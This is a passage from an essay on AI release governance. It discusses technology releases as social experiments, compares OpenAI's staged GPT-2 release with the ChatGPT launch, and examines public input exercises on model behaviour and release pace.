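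Sabel and Simon acknowledge a related danger. Managers can adopt peer review and performance measurement without intending to change what they do, which produces only paperwork. Or they can set the goals at the top and use the results to punish people, which turns a system meant for learning into surveillance. Sabel and Simon's version relies on front-line workers to notice what the rules have missed and gives them a formal part in rewriting those rules. This protects the knowledge of teachers and nurses better than a conventional hierarchy does, but it does less for pupils and patients unless they or their representatives also take part in the review.

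So the objection is a sound warning about who takes part, but it does not show that experts must take over. In Dorf and Sabel's example of community policing in Chicago, residents and police officers decided together which local problems to tackle, and residents could see for themselves whether the drug dealing on their corner had stopped. Outsiders find it harder to check results when the evidence is technical and belongs to a private company. They then need their own investigators, with a legal right to the evidence, and some way to act on the findings.

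## When releasing a technology counts as an experiment

Stockholm planned its congestion charge as a trial and arranged in advance to learn from it. Companies rarely release new technologies this way. They put a product on the market, people find uses for it, and somebody may later try to work out what changed. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether such a release counts as an experiment.

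### What an experimenter does

In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) defines an experiment as a procedure in which someone intervenes in an object of study, aiming at an outcome that is predictable in at least some respects. By "predictable" he means that repeating the intervention should produce the same kind of result, even if nobody knew beforehand what it would be. Studying something without intervening, as astronomers do, is only observation.

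Hansson calls experiments that seek knowledge for its own sake, such as particle collisions in physics, epistemic experiments. Action-guiding experiments, such as a trial of a painkiller, test whether a measure that people might really adopt brings about something they want, by trying it. Farmers and craftsmen ran action-guiding experiments long before there were scientists. The Mende people of Sierra Leone have a word, *hungoo*, for trials such as planting two seeds in adjacent rows and comparing the output. The builders of Gothic cathedrals made each set of pillars a little slimmer than the last and looked for cracks in the mortar to see where the structure needed more support.

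The cathedral builders come closest to what AI developers say they are doing. They went slightly beyond what had already worked, then checked for known signs of trouble, such as cracks in the mortar, before going further. But there are no agreed signs of trouble for a chatbot in schools, where test scores, homework and teachers' hours may all change at once, some for better and some for worse.

People also call things experiments when nobody has arranged to learn from them. In 1993 Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and two years later it went up to 110. The director of the Road Safety Authority announced the change as an "experiment". Hansson points out that it had no study design, no protocol, no principles for judging the result and no cut-off point at which rising deaths would end it. Doctors asked for the sort of ethical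 review a medical trial would get, but the authorities ignored them, and the faster traffic killed more people.

The higher speed limit was a de facto experiment, meaning that something with unknown effects was introduced without a plan for learning from it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that bringing any really new technology into society starts out this way, since surprises are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. He thinks society can't avoid such experiments but can make them deliberate and responsible.

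### Losing control outside the laboratory

An experimenter in a laboratory chooses the system to study, sets the conditions and decides when to stop. This assumes that the experimenter stands outside the system. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that the assumption fails for systems such as electricity grids and public transport, which work only if the equipment, laws, billing and people fit together. The people act for their own reasons and may strike or refuse an instruction they think is wrong. They disagree about what the system is for, and some redesign parts of it from within. The system can also behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from its parts, as some blackouts seem to show.

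Being able to stop an experiment is also a limited safeguard, because stopping may not undo the harm. An engineer can stop loading a beam once it buckles, but the beam stays bent. Kroes expects some social changes to be irreversible in the same way.

Kroes also objects that the product changes along the way. In a proper experiment the system under study stays the same, and if it changes, a new experiment has begun. Technology companies constantly revise their products, so it becomes unclear "what is learned about what". Suppose pupils write better essays in the second year of using a chatbot. The model may have improved, the teachers may have set different essays, or the pupils may have got better at using it. Kroes suggests that Ansell's idea of design experiments, in which practitioners keep refining an intervention in a messy setting, may fit new technologies better, but he then wonders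 whether these are experiments at all.

Kroes's argument seems too strict for software faults. If a model deletes a user's files, engineers can often recreate the conditions, repair the model and check that the fault has gone. But they cannot rerun a school year to see how AI changed it. The argument therefore does little to weaken the claim that release teaches developers about safety, but it considerably weakens any hope that release alone will reveal what AI does to society.

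### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel derived sixteen conditions for judging whether it is acceptable to introduce a technology when nobody can fully control its introduction. He took the articles of three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the United States' Common Rule), sorted them under four principles of medical ethics, and then adapted them to technology.

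| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Someone monitors the data and the risks, with respect for privacy. 3. The organisers can and will adapt or stop the experiment. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large harms and learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. They do not undermine society's resilience. |
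| Beneficence (doing good) | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. It is clear who is responsible for each stage, from setting up to stopping. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The people exposed know about it. 11. Democratically legitimised bodies approve it. 12. The people exposed can influence how it is set up, run, judged and stopped. 13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or benefit particularly. 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. 16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

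Lock-in means that switching to something else has become very hard. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* (Asveld, 2016) gives the example of European biofuels. From 2003 the EU promoted crop-based fuels to cut emissions. Evidence then grew that farmers elsewhere were clearing land to replace the lost food, which could make some biofuels worse for the climate than petrol. The European Commission proposed that these fuels should count for no more than 5 per cent of energy in transport. Producers and several member states resisted, and the cap went up to 7 per cent, so the EU could only partly act on what it had learned. An industry representative argued that stricter rules would be unfair to companies that had already invested.

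The largest departure from medical ethics concerns consent. Each patient in a drug trial must agree to take part. Van de Poel thinks this can't work for most new technologies, because nobody can identify everyone who will be affected, and because each of them would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. People also can't be told the risks, as patients usually are, when the risks are unknown. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had suggested that a group representing people with similar interests could consent on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether that group would have to be unanimous. If so, each member would have a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that this is still informed consent.

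He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimised bodies. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for the general good, he adds conditions on influence, withdrawal, and justice to protect them. He treats each of the sixteen conditions as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist, and says people should revise the list as they gain experience with it. Others are stricter about some conditions. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016) report in *Editors’ Overview* that Jan Bergen, for example, treats reversibility as indispensable.

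The conditions on approval and influence require much the same things as framing and revising. The conditions on containment, scaling and lock-in add practical limits on how far and how fast a technology may spread.

### Testing language models on the world

Van de Poel wrote before large language models existed, but Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, uses the same four principles to examine deliberate tests of such models in schools, offices and other everyday settings. The case for these tests is strong because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mostly cover abilities that somebody already suspects, and a model that scores well may not perform as well in a real workplace.

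Mollen is less confident that the learning will reach the right people. Companies increasingly do the research, choose its topics and keep the data. A ministry that tries out a chatbot usually has only paid access to it, so if something goes wrong, it can change how it uses the chatbot or stop using it, but it can't repair the model. Mollen adds that even developers can't fix a language model as they would a toaster. That is fair, though OpenAI did retrain its long-task model after its staff found failures.

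Withdrawal is even harder. A student can stop using ChatGPT, but the teacher who has to mark the student's essay cannot opt out of its effects. Mollen (2025) concludes in *Prototype Ethics* that real-world research often cannot honour informed consent or the right to withdraw without becoming something quite different. If so, such research has to rely more on democratic approval.

### GPT-2: nine months, four sizes

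OpenAI tried to meet some of these conditions when it released GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and its largest version could write several plausible paragraphs. In February, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam. It released a much smaller version instead, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

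The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

Between the steps, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the unreleased full model and assigned each a task. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect the model's output after the model was trained further. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

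The partners found grounds for concern. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers trained versions that produced propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. For example, if a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text, and 100 of 10,000 articles come from a machine, it will catch 95 of those but also wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a usable system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

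OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and partly because the model seemed only slightly more capable of producing credible text than the version already public. The full model scored 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, and the public version scored 6.72. But that public version had scored well above its predecessor's 6.07. If a company compares each new model only with its own previous release, every increase can look minor even as the total increase becomes large.

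Containment failed as well. OpenAI could not take back the weights it had published, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That same month, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full version. Offering a model only as a hosted service does not guarantee containment either. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

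As an action-guiding experiment, the staged release had an intervention, a desired outcome and people watching for trouble, but no comparison. The absence of visible misuse may mean that staging worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It had not said in advance what result would make it stop, and it chose the partners and made the final decision itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

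### ChatGPT: everyone at once

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", asked users for feedback, and ran a contest for the most useful reports. It described the launch as part of its iterative deployment, shaped by lessons from earlier models. This was partly true, since programmers had been using closely related models through the API for months, so the underlying ability was not a big advance.

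ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release, and the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Within a week of the release, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many looked right but were wrong. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks in early January, then reversed the ban in May. Neither the forum nor the schools had advance notice of the release, and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says even the board was not told beforehand.

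| Condition | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Outside partners studied set questions; nobody could track what people did with the published weights | OpenAI could see users' conversations and ratings; it had no comparable plan for studying schools or jobs |
| Containment | Weak: each release was permanent, and others copied the model | Technically better: the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, where it could change or withdraw it |
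| Gradual scaling | Four sizes over nine months, each open to anyone | A small step in ability, a huge one in the number of people exposed |
| Lock-in | Little: a few demonstrations and products, such as a tool that completes code | Rapid: habits, products and rival chatbots grew up within months |

A release can be gradual in capability or in the number of people it reaches. OpenAI's doctrine mostly concerns capability. Van de Poel's fifth condition concerns the size of the trial, because a mistake that reaches a thousand people does less damage than the same mistake reaching a hundred million. ChatGPT was a gradual step in capability but an abrupt one in scale. OpenAI could have capped the number of accounts, as it had done with a waiting list for GPT-3, and raised the cap as evidence came in, although competitors might have moved first and people without access might have complained of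 favouritism.

OpenAI could correct ChatGPT after release, which was a clear advantage over GPT-2. For ordinary software faults, that ability probably matters more than GPT-2's nine months of preparation, but it matters less for effects on people who never use ChatGPT.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

In 2025 OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a product of its thinking before it adopted iterative deployment. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of "rewriting history". Brundage argued that the release was an early case of iterative deployment, because the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and that caution that proves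 unnecessary may still have been right given what people knew at the time.

The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI's later account is accurate about February, when it withheld the full model, but leaves out the following nine months. By November other organisations had published larger models, but OpenAI still completed its staged plan to give the field a test case. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI had no historical examples of handling high-stakes research, so the company was generating its own evidence. In the same article, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI applauded the gradual release, though he doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

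Brundage's deeper worry was that OpenAI would put the burden of proof on those who raised concerns, treating the concerns as alarmist and continuing to release unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The GPT-2 procedure at least required the company to look for evidence before each step. If people remember the episode as an embarrassment, the next developer who wants to wait nine months will find the delay harder to justify.

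### What European law asks of a test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some real-world tests much as van de Poel would. Its testing rules apply when a company wants to try a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, on people before putting it on the market. Outside supervised schemes called sandboxes, the company must get the national market surveillance authority to approve a testing plan, although in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

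The people tested must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. The company must protect vulnerable people, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Mollen sees a benefit in giving governments a point at which they can influence the research, and a danger that companies will treat the rules as a formality. The rules do not require, as van de Poel does, that the people exposed influence the design of the test. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the rules' starting date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on selling such systems, in some cases until December 2027.

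An ordinary launch requires no approved plan, time limit or consent from those affected. This makes some sense for high-risk systems, because the seller must first show that the product meets requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, and the test rules protect people who are exposed to the system before then. But a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because many people use it. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but they do not need approval before release. A company therefore has to get consent from each applicant if it tests a recruitment tool on 300 of them, but can release a chatbot to 300 million people without the consent of anyone whose work it changes.

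### Why object only to the trial?

The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thinks people often see a trial as risky and an untested practice as safe, though nobody knows whether the practice is safe. In "Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation" (2015), she called this the "A/B illusion", after the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and some another. She discussed the outcry over a Facebook study that had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users for a week to see whether the mood of the posts affected their own. Yet Facebook regularly changes the feed for everyone, usually without publishing anything about the effects, and few people protest.

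She and her colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a catheter, and can either print the steps on the doctors' badges or hang them on a poster. Participants generally found either policy acceptable for all patients, but many objected to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion the same year. In their studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst option.

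Even if the effect is smaller than Meyer thinks, her argument applies to ChatGPT. Suppose OpenAI had first offered it to half of a country's school districts, chosen at random. Parents would have complained that the company was experimenting on their children. Instead, every district got it at once, and researchers lost the simplest way to find out how it affected learning. A staggered release would have exposed fewer children at first and produced more evidence about its effects. Some pupils in the other districts would have used it on their phones, but even an imperfect comparison would have been useful.

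Meyer's objection works against people who condemn the trial and accept the launch, however, but not against those who want a say in both. A hospital director is entitled to choose between the badge and the poster, so it is strange to deny the director a fair comparison of the two. No one had given OpenAI that kind of authority over classrooms. If a company needs permission to change something for everybody, it also needs permission to change it for half of them.

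Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, draws a different lesson from a similar inconsistency. University scientists must usually follow research ethics rules, while a company can do the same thing to the same people without following them. When the two work together, the company can collect data that the scientists may not. Mollen would make the requirements consistent across academic and corporate research. But if the law covers only deliberate tests, a developer can avoid its requirements by launching without one. The duties to monitor, scale up slowly and stop would therefore have to depend on how many people a release may affect and how badly, whether or not the developer calls it an experiment.

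## Who frames the questions before a release

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, people at the company had to decide whether to release it, when, and to whom. They also had to decide what it was for, what would count as failure, and how the model should answer questions on topics such as abortion. Together these decisions frame a release. Since 2023 developers have asked members of the public several times how a model should behave, but they have barely asked about the other decisions.

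At the launch, OpenAI asked users for feedback. Cooper (2023) noted in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* that the form only let users approve or disapprove of a single answer and suggest a better one. Users had no way to discuss with one another what good answers would look like, or where people should and should not use the system.

### What developers have asked the public

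In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), said decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it limited the grants to questions about model behaviour, because the company could test those by comparing two versions of a model. Its sample questions included whether assistants should give medical advice, and whether a request for a picture of "a CEO" should produce a varied set of people. Teams could also write their own questions. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and report by 20 October. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, "at least for now", and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

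OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the findings of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans each supported, even on vaccines. OpenAI had asked for rules, and the team's participants also favoured a clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly as AI changes and people understand it better, with 85 per cent support on average.

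Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI responded by setting up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models, but announced no change to a released model.

While the grants were under way, OpenAI also took part in the one exercise in which the public came close to being asked what would count as failure. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked endings, and added their own, to a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the report. It did not commit to holding back a model that did badly on the public's main worries.

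Anthropic went further that year by training a model on what people told it. It already used a "constitution", a list of written principles that an AI system uses to judge a model's answers during training. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it sent about 1,000 Americans an invitation that read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

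For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers then trained two models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's standard constitution. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, with the public's leaning more towards objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well in language and mathematics, which counters the common doubt that public input would make a model worse. However, Anthropic kept that model for research. Only one of the public's principles, encouraging respect for disability rights, was added to a model the company sold, Claude 3, in 2024.

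OpenAI's largest exercise of this kind concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the researchers compared its rankings with the participants'.

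People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates slightly how well the document itself matches people's views. OpenAI pointed out that the ranking model had been trained on human preferences, which likely influenced how it read the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

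Staff and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the survey, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted models to be allowed to write erotica for consenting adults and more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI did not adopt either change.

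OpenAI had a respectable reason to refuse the tailored political content, since someone judging one answer at a time can't see what happens when a campaign sends a million different ones. But the researchers never took that reason or the final proposals back to the participants to see whether they would change their minds. The company also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the hierarchy of instructions its models follow, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and programmers cannot override.

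OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which any employee can propose a change and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback. Publishing the document helps outsiders, who can compare it with what the models do, but they have no vote on it.

Public input exercises in 2026 have grown more in size than in power. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Of those surveyed, 48 per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64 per cent feared that AI would take jobs. These answers bear on what AI should be for, which earlier surveys hardly covered, but they do not show whether respondents think the next model should be released.

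Anthropic also published a new and much longer constitution that January. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the California Law Review, argues that such a thorough document can make questions the public should still be debating look settled, and that it plainly leaves the decisions to Anthropic. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists an assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and the Engaged California programme, all outside the companies. Rose previously worked at Meta, which began running public forums on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums have since grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how firms should design AI.

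### Who chose the question, and who had to obey the answer

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing exercises like these, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an organisation has handed over. The paper describes a democratic process as one that starts with a remit, the question people are to decide, and ends with a decision. It illustrates the levels with rules about how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

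| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes the rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the panel's rules if they are feasible |
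| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's 2023 exercise as arguably L1, along with Meta's forums. Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had set in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. By the same definitions, none of OpenAI's exercises goes beyond L1.

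| Exercise | Who set the remit | Level | Reported effect on a shipped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking, 2023 | The Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI as its audience | L1 | None |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | OpenAI, though teams could add questions | L1 at most | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner; participants could add rules | L1 | One clause |
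| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | L1 | Some changes to the Model Spec, which guides training |
| Anthropic's national survey, 2026 | Anthropic | L1 at most | None |

A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative. They put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 because it regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but the board was not designed to represent the public.

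The scale also measures who answers a question more than who picks it. A company could reach L3 by letting a citizens' panel decide how many emojis its chatbot uses and promising to follow the decision. The public gains control of the agenda only at L5. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a similar complaint from Claudia Chwalisz, who works on citizens' assemblies. She said that AI companies exclude key questions from discussion, and asked whether a process that a company commissions to govern itself can count as oversight or is only a search for legitimacy.

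Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for handing a decision to the public when it affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. These criteria are close to Dewey's definition of a public. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. By their criteria, the public has a stronger claim to decide that threshold than to decide most of the questions OpenAI put to its grant teams.

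### What was wrong with the OpenAI programme

In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) studied the program's call for proposals and the ten teams' reports, and interviewed or exchanged emails with members of six teams. They found that most of the projects shared six assumptions: that participation had to work at a large scale, that it concerned one general model, that one procedure would suit every topic, that the result should be a set of abstract principles, that people should reach consensus on those principles, and that the participants should be a representative sample.

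The demand for principles limits what people can say more than anything else does. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do. A participant can make such a statement only by assuming that the AI will be deployed. Someone who thinks a crisis helpline should not use a chatbot can propose that it be polite and refer callers to a nurse, but the format leaves little room for the objection itself. Moats and Ganguly would ask people about their problems and fears first. They point to one of the ten projects, Ubuntu-AI, which worked with African artists on an image generator that would credit and pay the artists whose work it drew on. The participating artists had a say in who profits, which a list of principles for ChatGPT would not have given them.

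Moats and Ganguly also quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation PopVox, who said that an exercise that binds nobody is merely "market research". That is too strict as a general rule, since a parliamentary committee hears witnesses without having to follow their advice. But voters can remove its members, whereas the people OpenAI consulted had no power over the company.

Most of the grant team members interviewed were happy with the project and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. But many also had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These impressions are weak evidence of what the company intended, and Moats and Ganguly accept that the project was a pilot. Nobody should expect its $1 million in grants to produce a constitution. Still, OpenAI had two years between the grants and the 2025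 survey to widen the remit, and the survey gave participants less freedom over the questions than the grant teams had.

### The missing question of pace

None of these exercises covered how quickly companies should release new models. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann called this the "politics of pace" in a 2023 conference talk on the rush to deploy generative AI. Zimmermann asks how to democratise it in the title of the talk, which was published only as a one-page abstract. The question treats speed as something for people to decide together, while developers more often present it as a result of competition. Pace also affects every other part of framing, because a public that needs a year to form a view can't frame the questions for releases that come every few months.

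Even OpenAI's board, which was responsible for oversight, may have had no say in the timing of the company's most important release, ChatGPT. In 2022 the nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with her recollection of events. The failure to tell the board may also have been innocent, since staff saw ChatGPT as a modest preview and boards do not usually approve every product. But if Toner is right, the people who underestimated the launch also decided it was too minor to mention to the board.

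The public has firmer views on speed than on most details of model behaviour. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fewer adults gave high importance to the two usual arguments for speed, with only about half doing so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

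Some of the more dramatic poll figures need careful interpretation. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while the country puts safeguards in place. The question combines two different pauses and mentions only the benefit, so someone who objects to a data centre near their home may well say yes. Another poll Austin cites found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, wording that at least includes a drawback.

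Polls also have the weakness Dewey saw in voting without discussion, because they add up opinions people have formed separately. A company can't learn from the answer "too fast" whether to wait three months or three years, or what to do in the meantime. The figures do show that a large majority is unhappy with a decision it has had no say in.

In September 2026 the people who do decide began to argue publicly about the pace of AI development. On 12 September Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly, and within hours Altman agreed. President Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. At the White House later that month, their leaders signed a voluntary agreement that allowed them to meet regularly on safety standards. Austin objects that there was no legislation, open process or public vote behind any of this. Trump had an electoral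 mandate, but a vote for a president covers hundreds of issues, and the White House settled this one in private with the companies it might have regulated.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose giving the question to a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. They argue that each company and each country would prefer a shared slowdown but fears that the others will race ahead. Independent evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its word, but rivals will not trust evaluators whom that company has brought in and who apply its own risk thresholds. The assembly would be a witness that all sides could believe. But it too would operate at L1 unless governments or companies agreed beforehand to follow its verdict.

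An assembly could set conditions for releases in advance instead of meeting before every launch. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a similar approach for emergencies, in which citizens set limits beforehand so that officials can act quickly and the public knows how far they may go. For releases, citizens or their representatives might decide, for example, that no company may offer a more capable AI companion to children until independent researchers have studied the previous one for a year. Engineers would still decide when the new model was ready.

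### Can people frame something they have never used?

A developer might reply that all this asks too much of people. Few could have said anything useful about ChatGPT in October 2022, because they had no idea what it was. On this view, release has to come first because it gives people the experience they need to ask sensible questions.

Moats and Ganguly's own work provides some support. They held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata and expected them to object to examples from Western culture, but a quiz question about a quick brown fox did not bother the teachers. After the group had watched ChatGPT write several quizzes, one teacher pointed out that if teachers all over India used it, the questions might become so similar that students could predict them. Nobody, including the researchers, had thought of that beforehand. But the teachers discovered the problem during a short demonstration,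 in a group the researchers had recruited through personal contacts, and the product did not have to be released across the country for them to do so.

Britain also consulted the public about genetically modified crops, holding a national debate in 2003, when no farmer there was growing them commercially. The organisers first held nine workshops in which members of the public chose the issues. People asked whether the food was safe, who would profit, and whether they could trust the companies and the government. The public meetings that followed attracted mostly people who already had strong opinions, so the meetings were a poor guide to what the country thought. The workshops still show that people can raise good questions about a technology they don't yet use.

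A later case led to a binding decision. In 2012 Britain's fertility regulator consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. No child had been born by the method, and British law did not allow it in patients. The regulator used workshops, a representative survey, public meetings and an open questionnaire. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, but clinics need the regulator's approval for each patient. Before anyone had received the treatment, the public could therefore discuss whether to allow it, for whom and under what conditions.

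Mitochondrial donation has one purpose, while people use chatbots for thousands, many of which the makers did not foresee. Consultation before the launch would have missed some, perhaps most, of ChatGPT's effects, but it could still have established whether head teachers wanted warning before the start of term. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Nelson observes that societies began to use regulation and similar tools on cars, plastics and medicines only after severe harm. He recommends deliberation in which people learn about a technology and work out how it bears on values they already hold, such as public safety, because those values change more slowly than opinions about a new product.

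Developers can cite the public's inexperience as a reason to exclude it from release decisions only for so long. By late 2026, people had been using ChatGPT for four years. According to OpenAI's doctrine, people learn from each release what they need to judge the next. If that is true, they are now qualified to help decide when and on what conditions the next release should happen. If it isn't, the claim of collective choice loses its main support.

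### The case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that wider participation is the wrong goal. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), he makes five objections to proposals to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such proposals rest on weak grounds, because developing AI does not generally need the kind of democratic justification that a state needs for its power. They also duplicate existing institutions, and they take time and money, which creates further injustices. Finally, he considers them morally short-sighted and a poor remedy for the injustices they are meant to address.

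The public-input exercises support some of this. OpenAI's grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access, so the people with the least contact with AI also had the least say. OpenAI noted that participants in the 2025 survey judged erotica without considering children's safety, a good example of moral short-sightedness. A panel on how chatbots should behave would also do little for someone whom a hiring program has unfairly rejected, who needs a law against discrimination and a court that enforces it.

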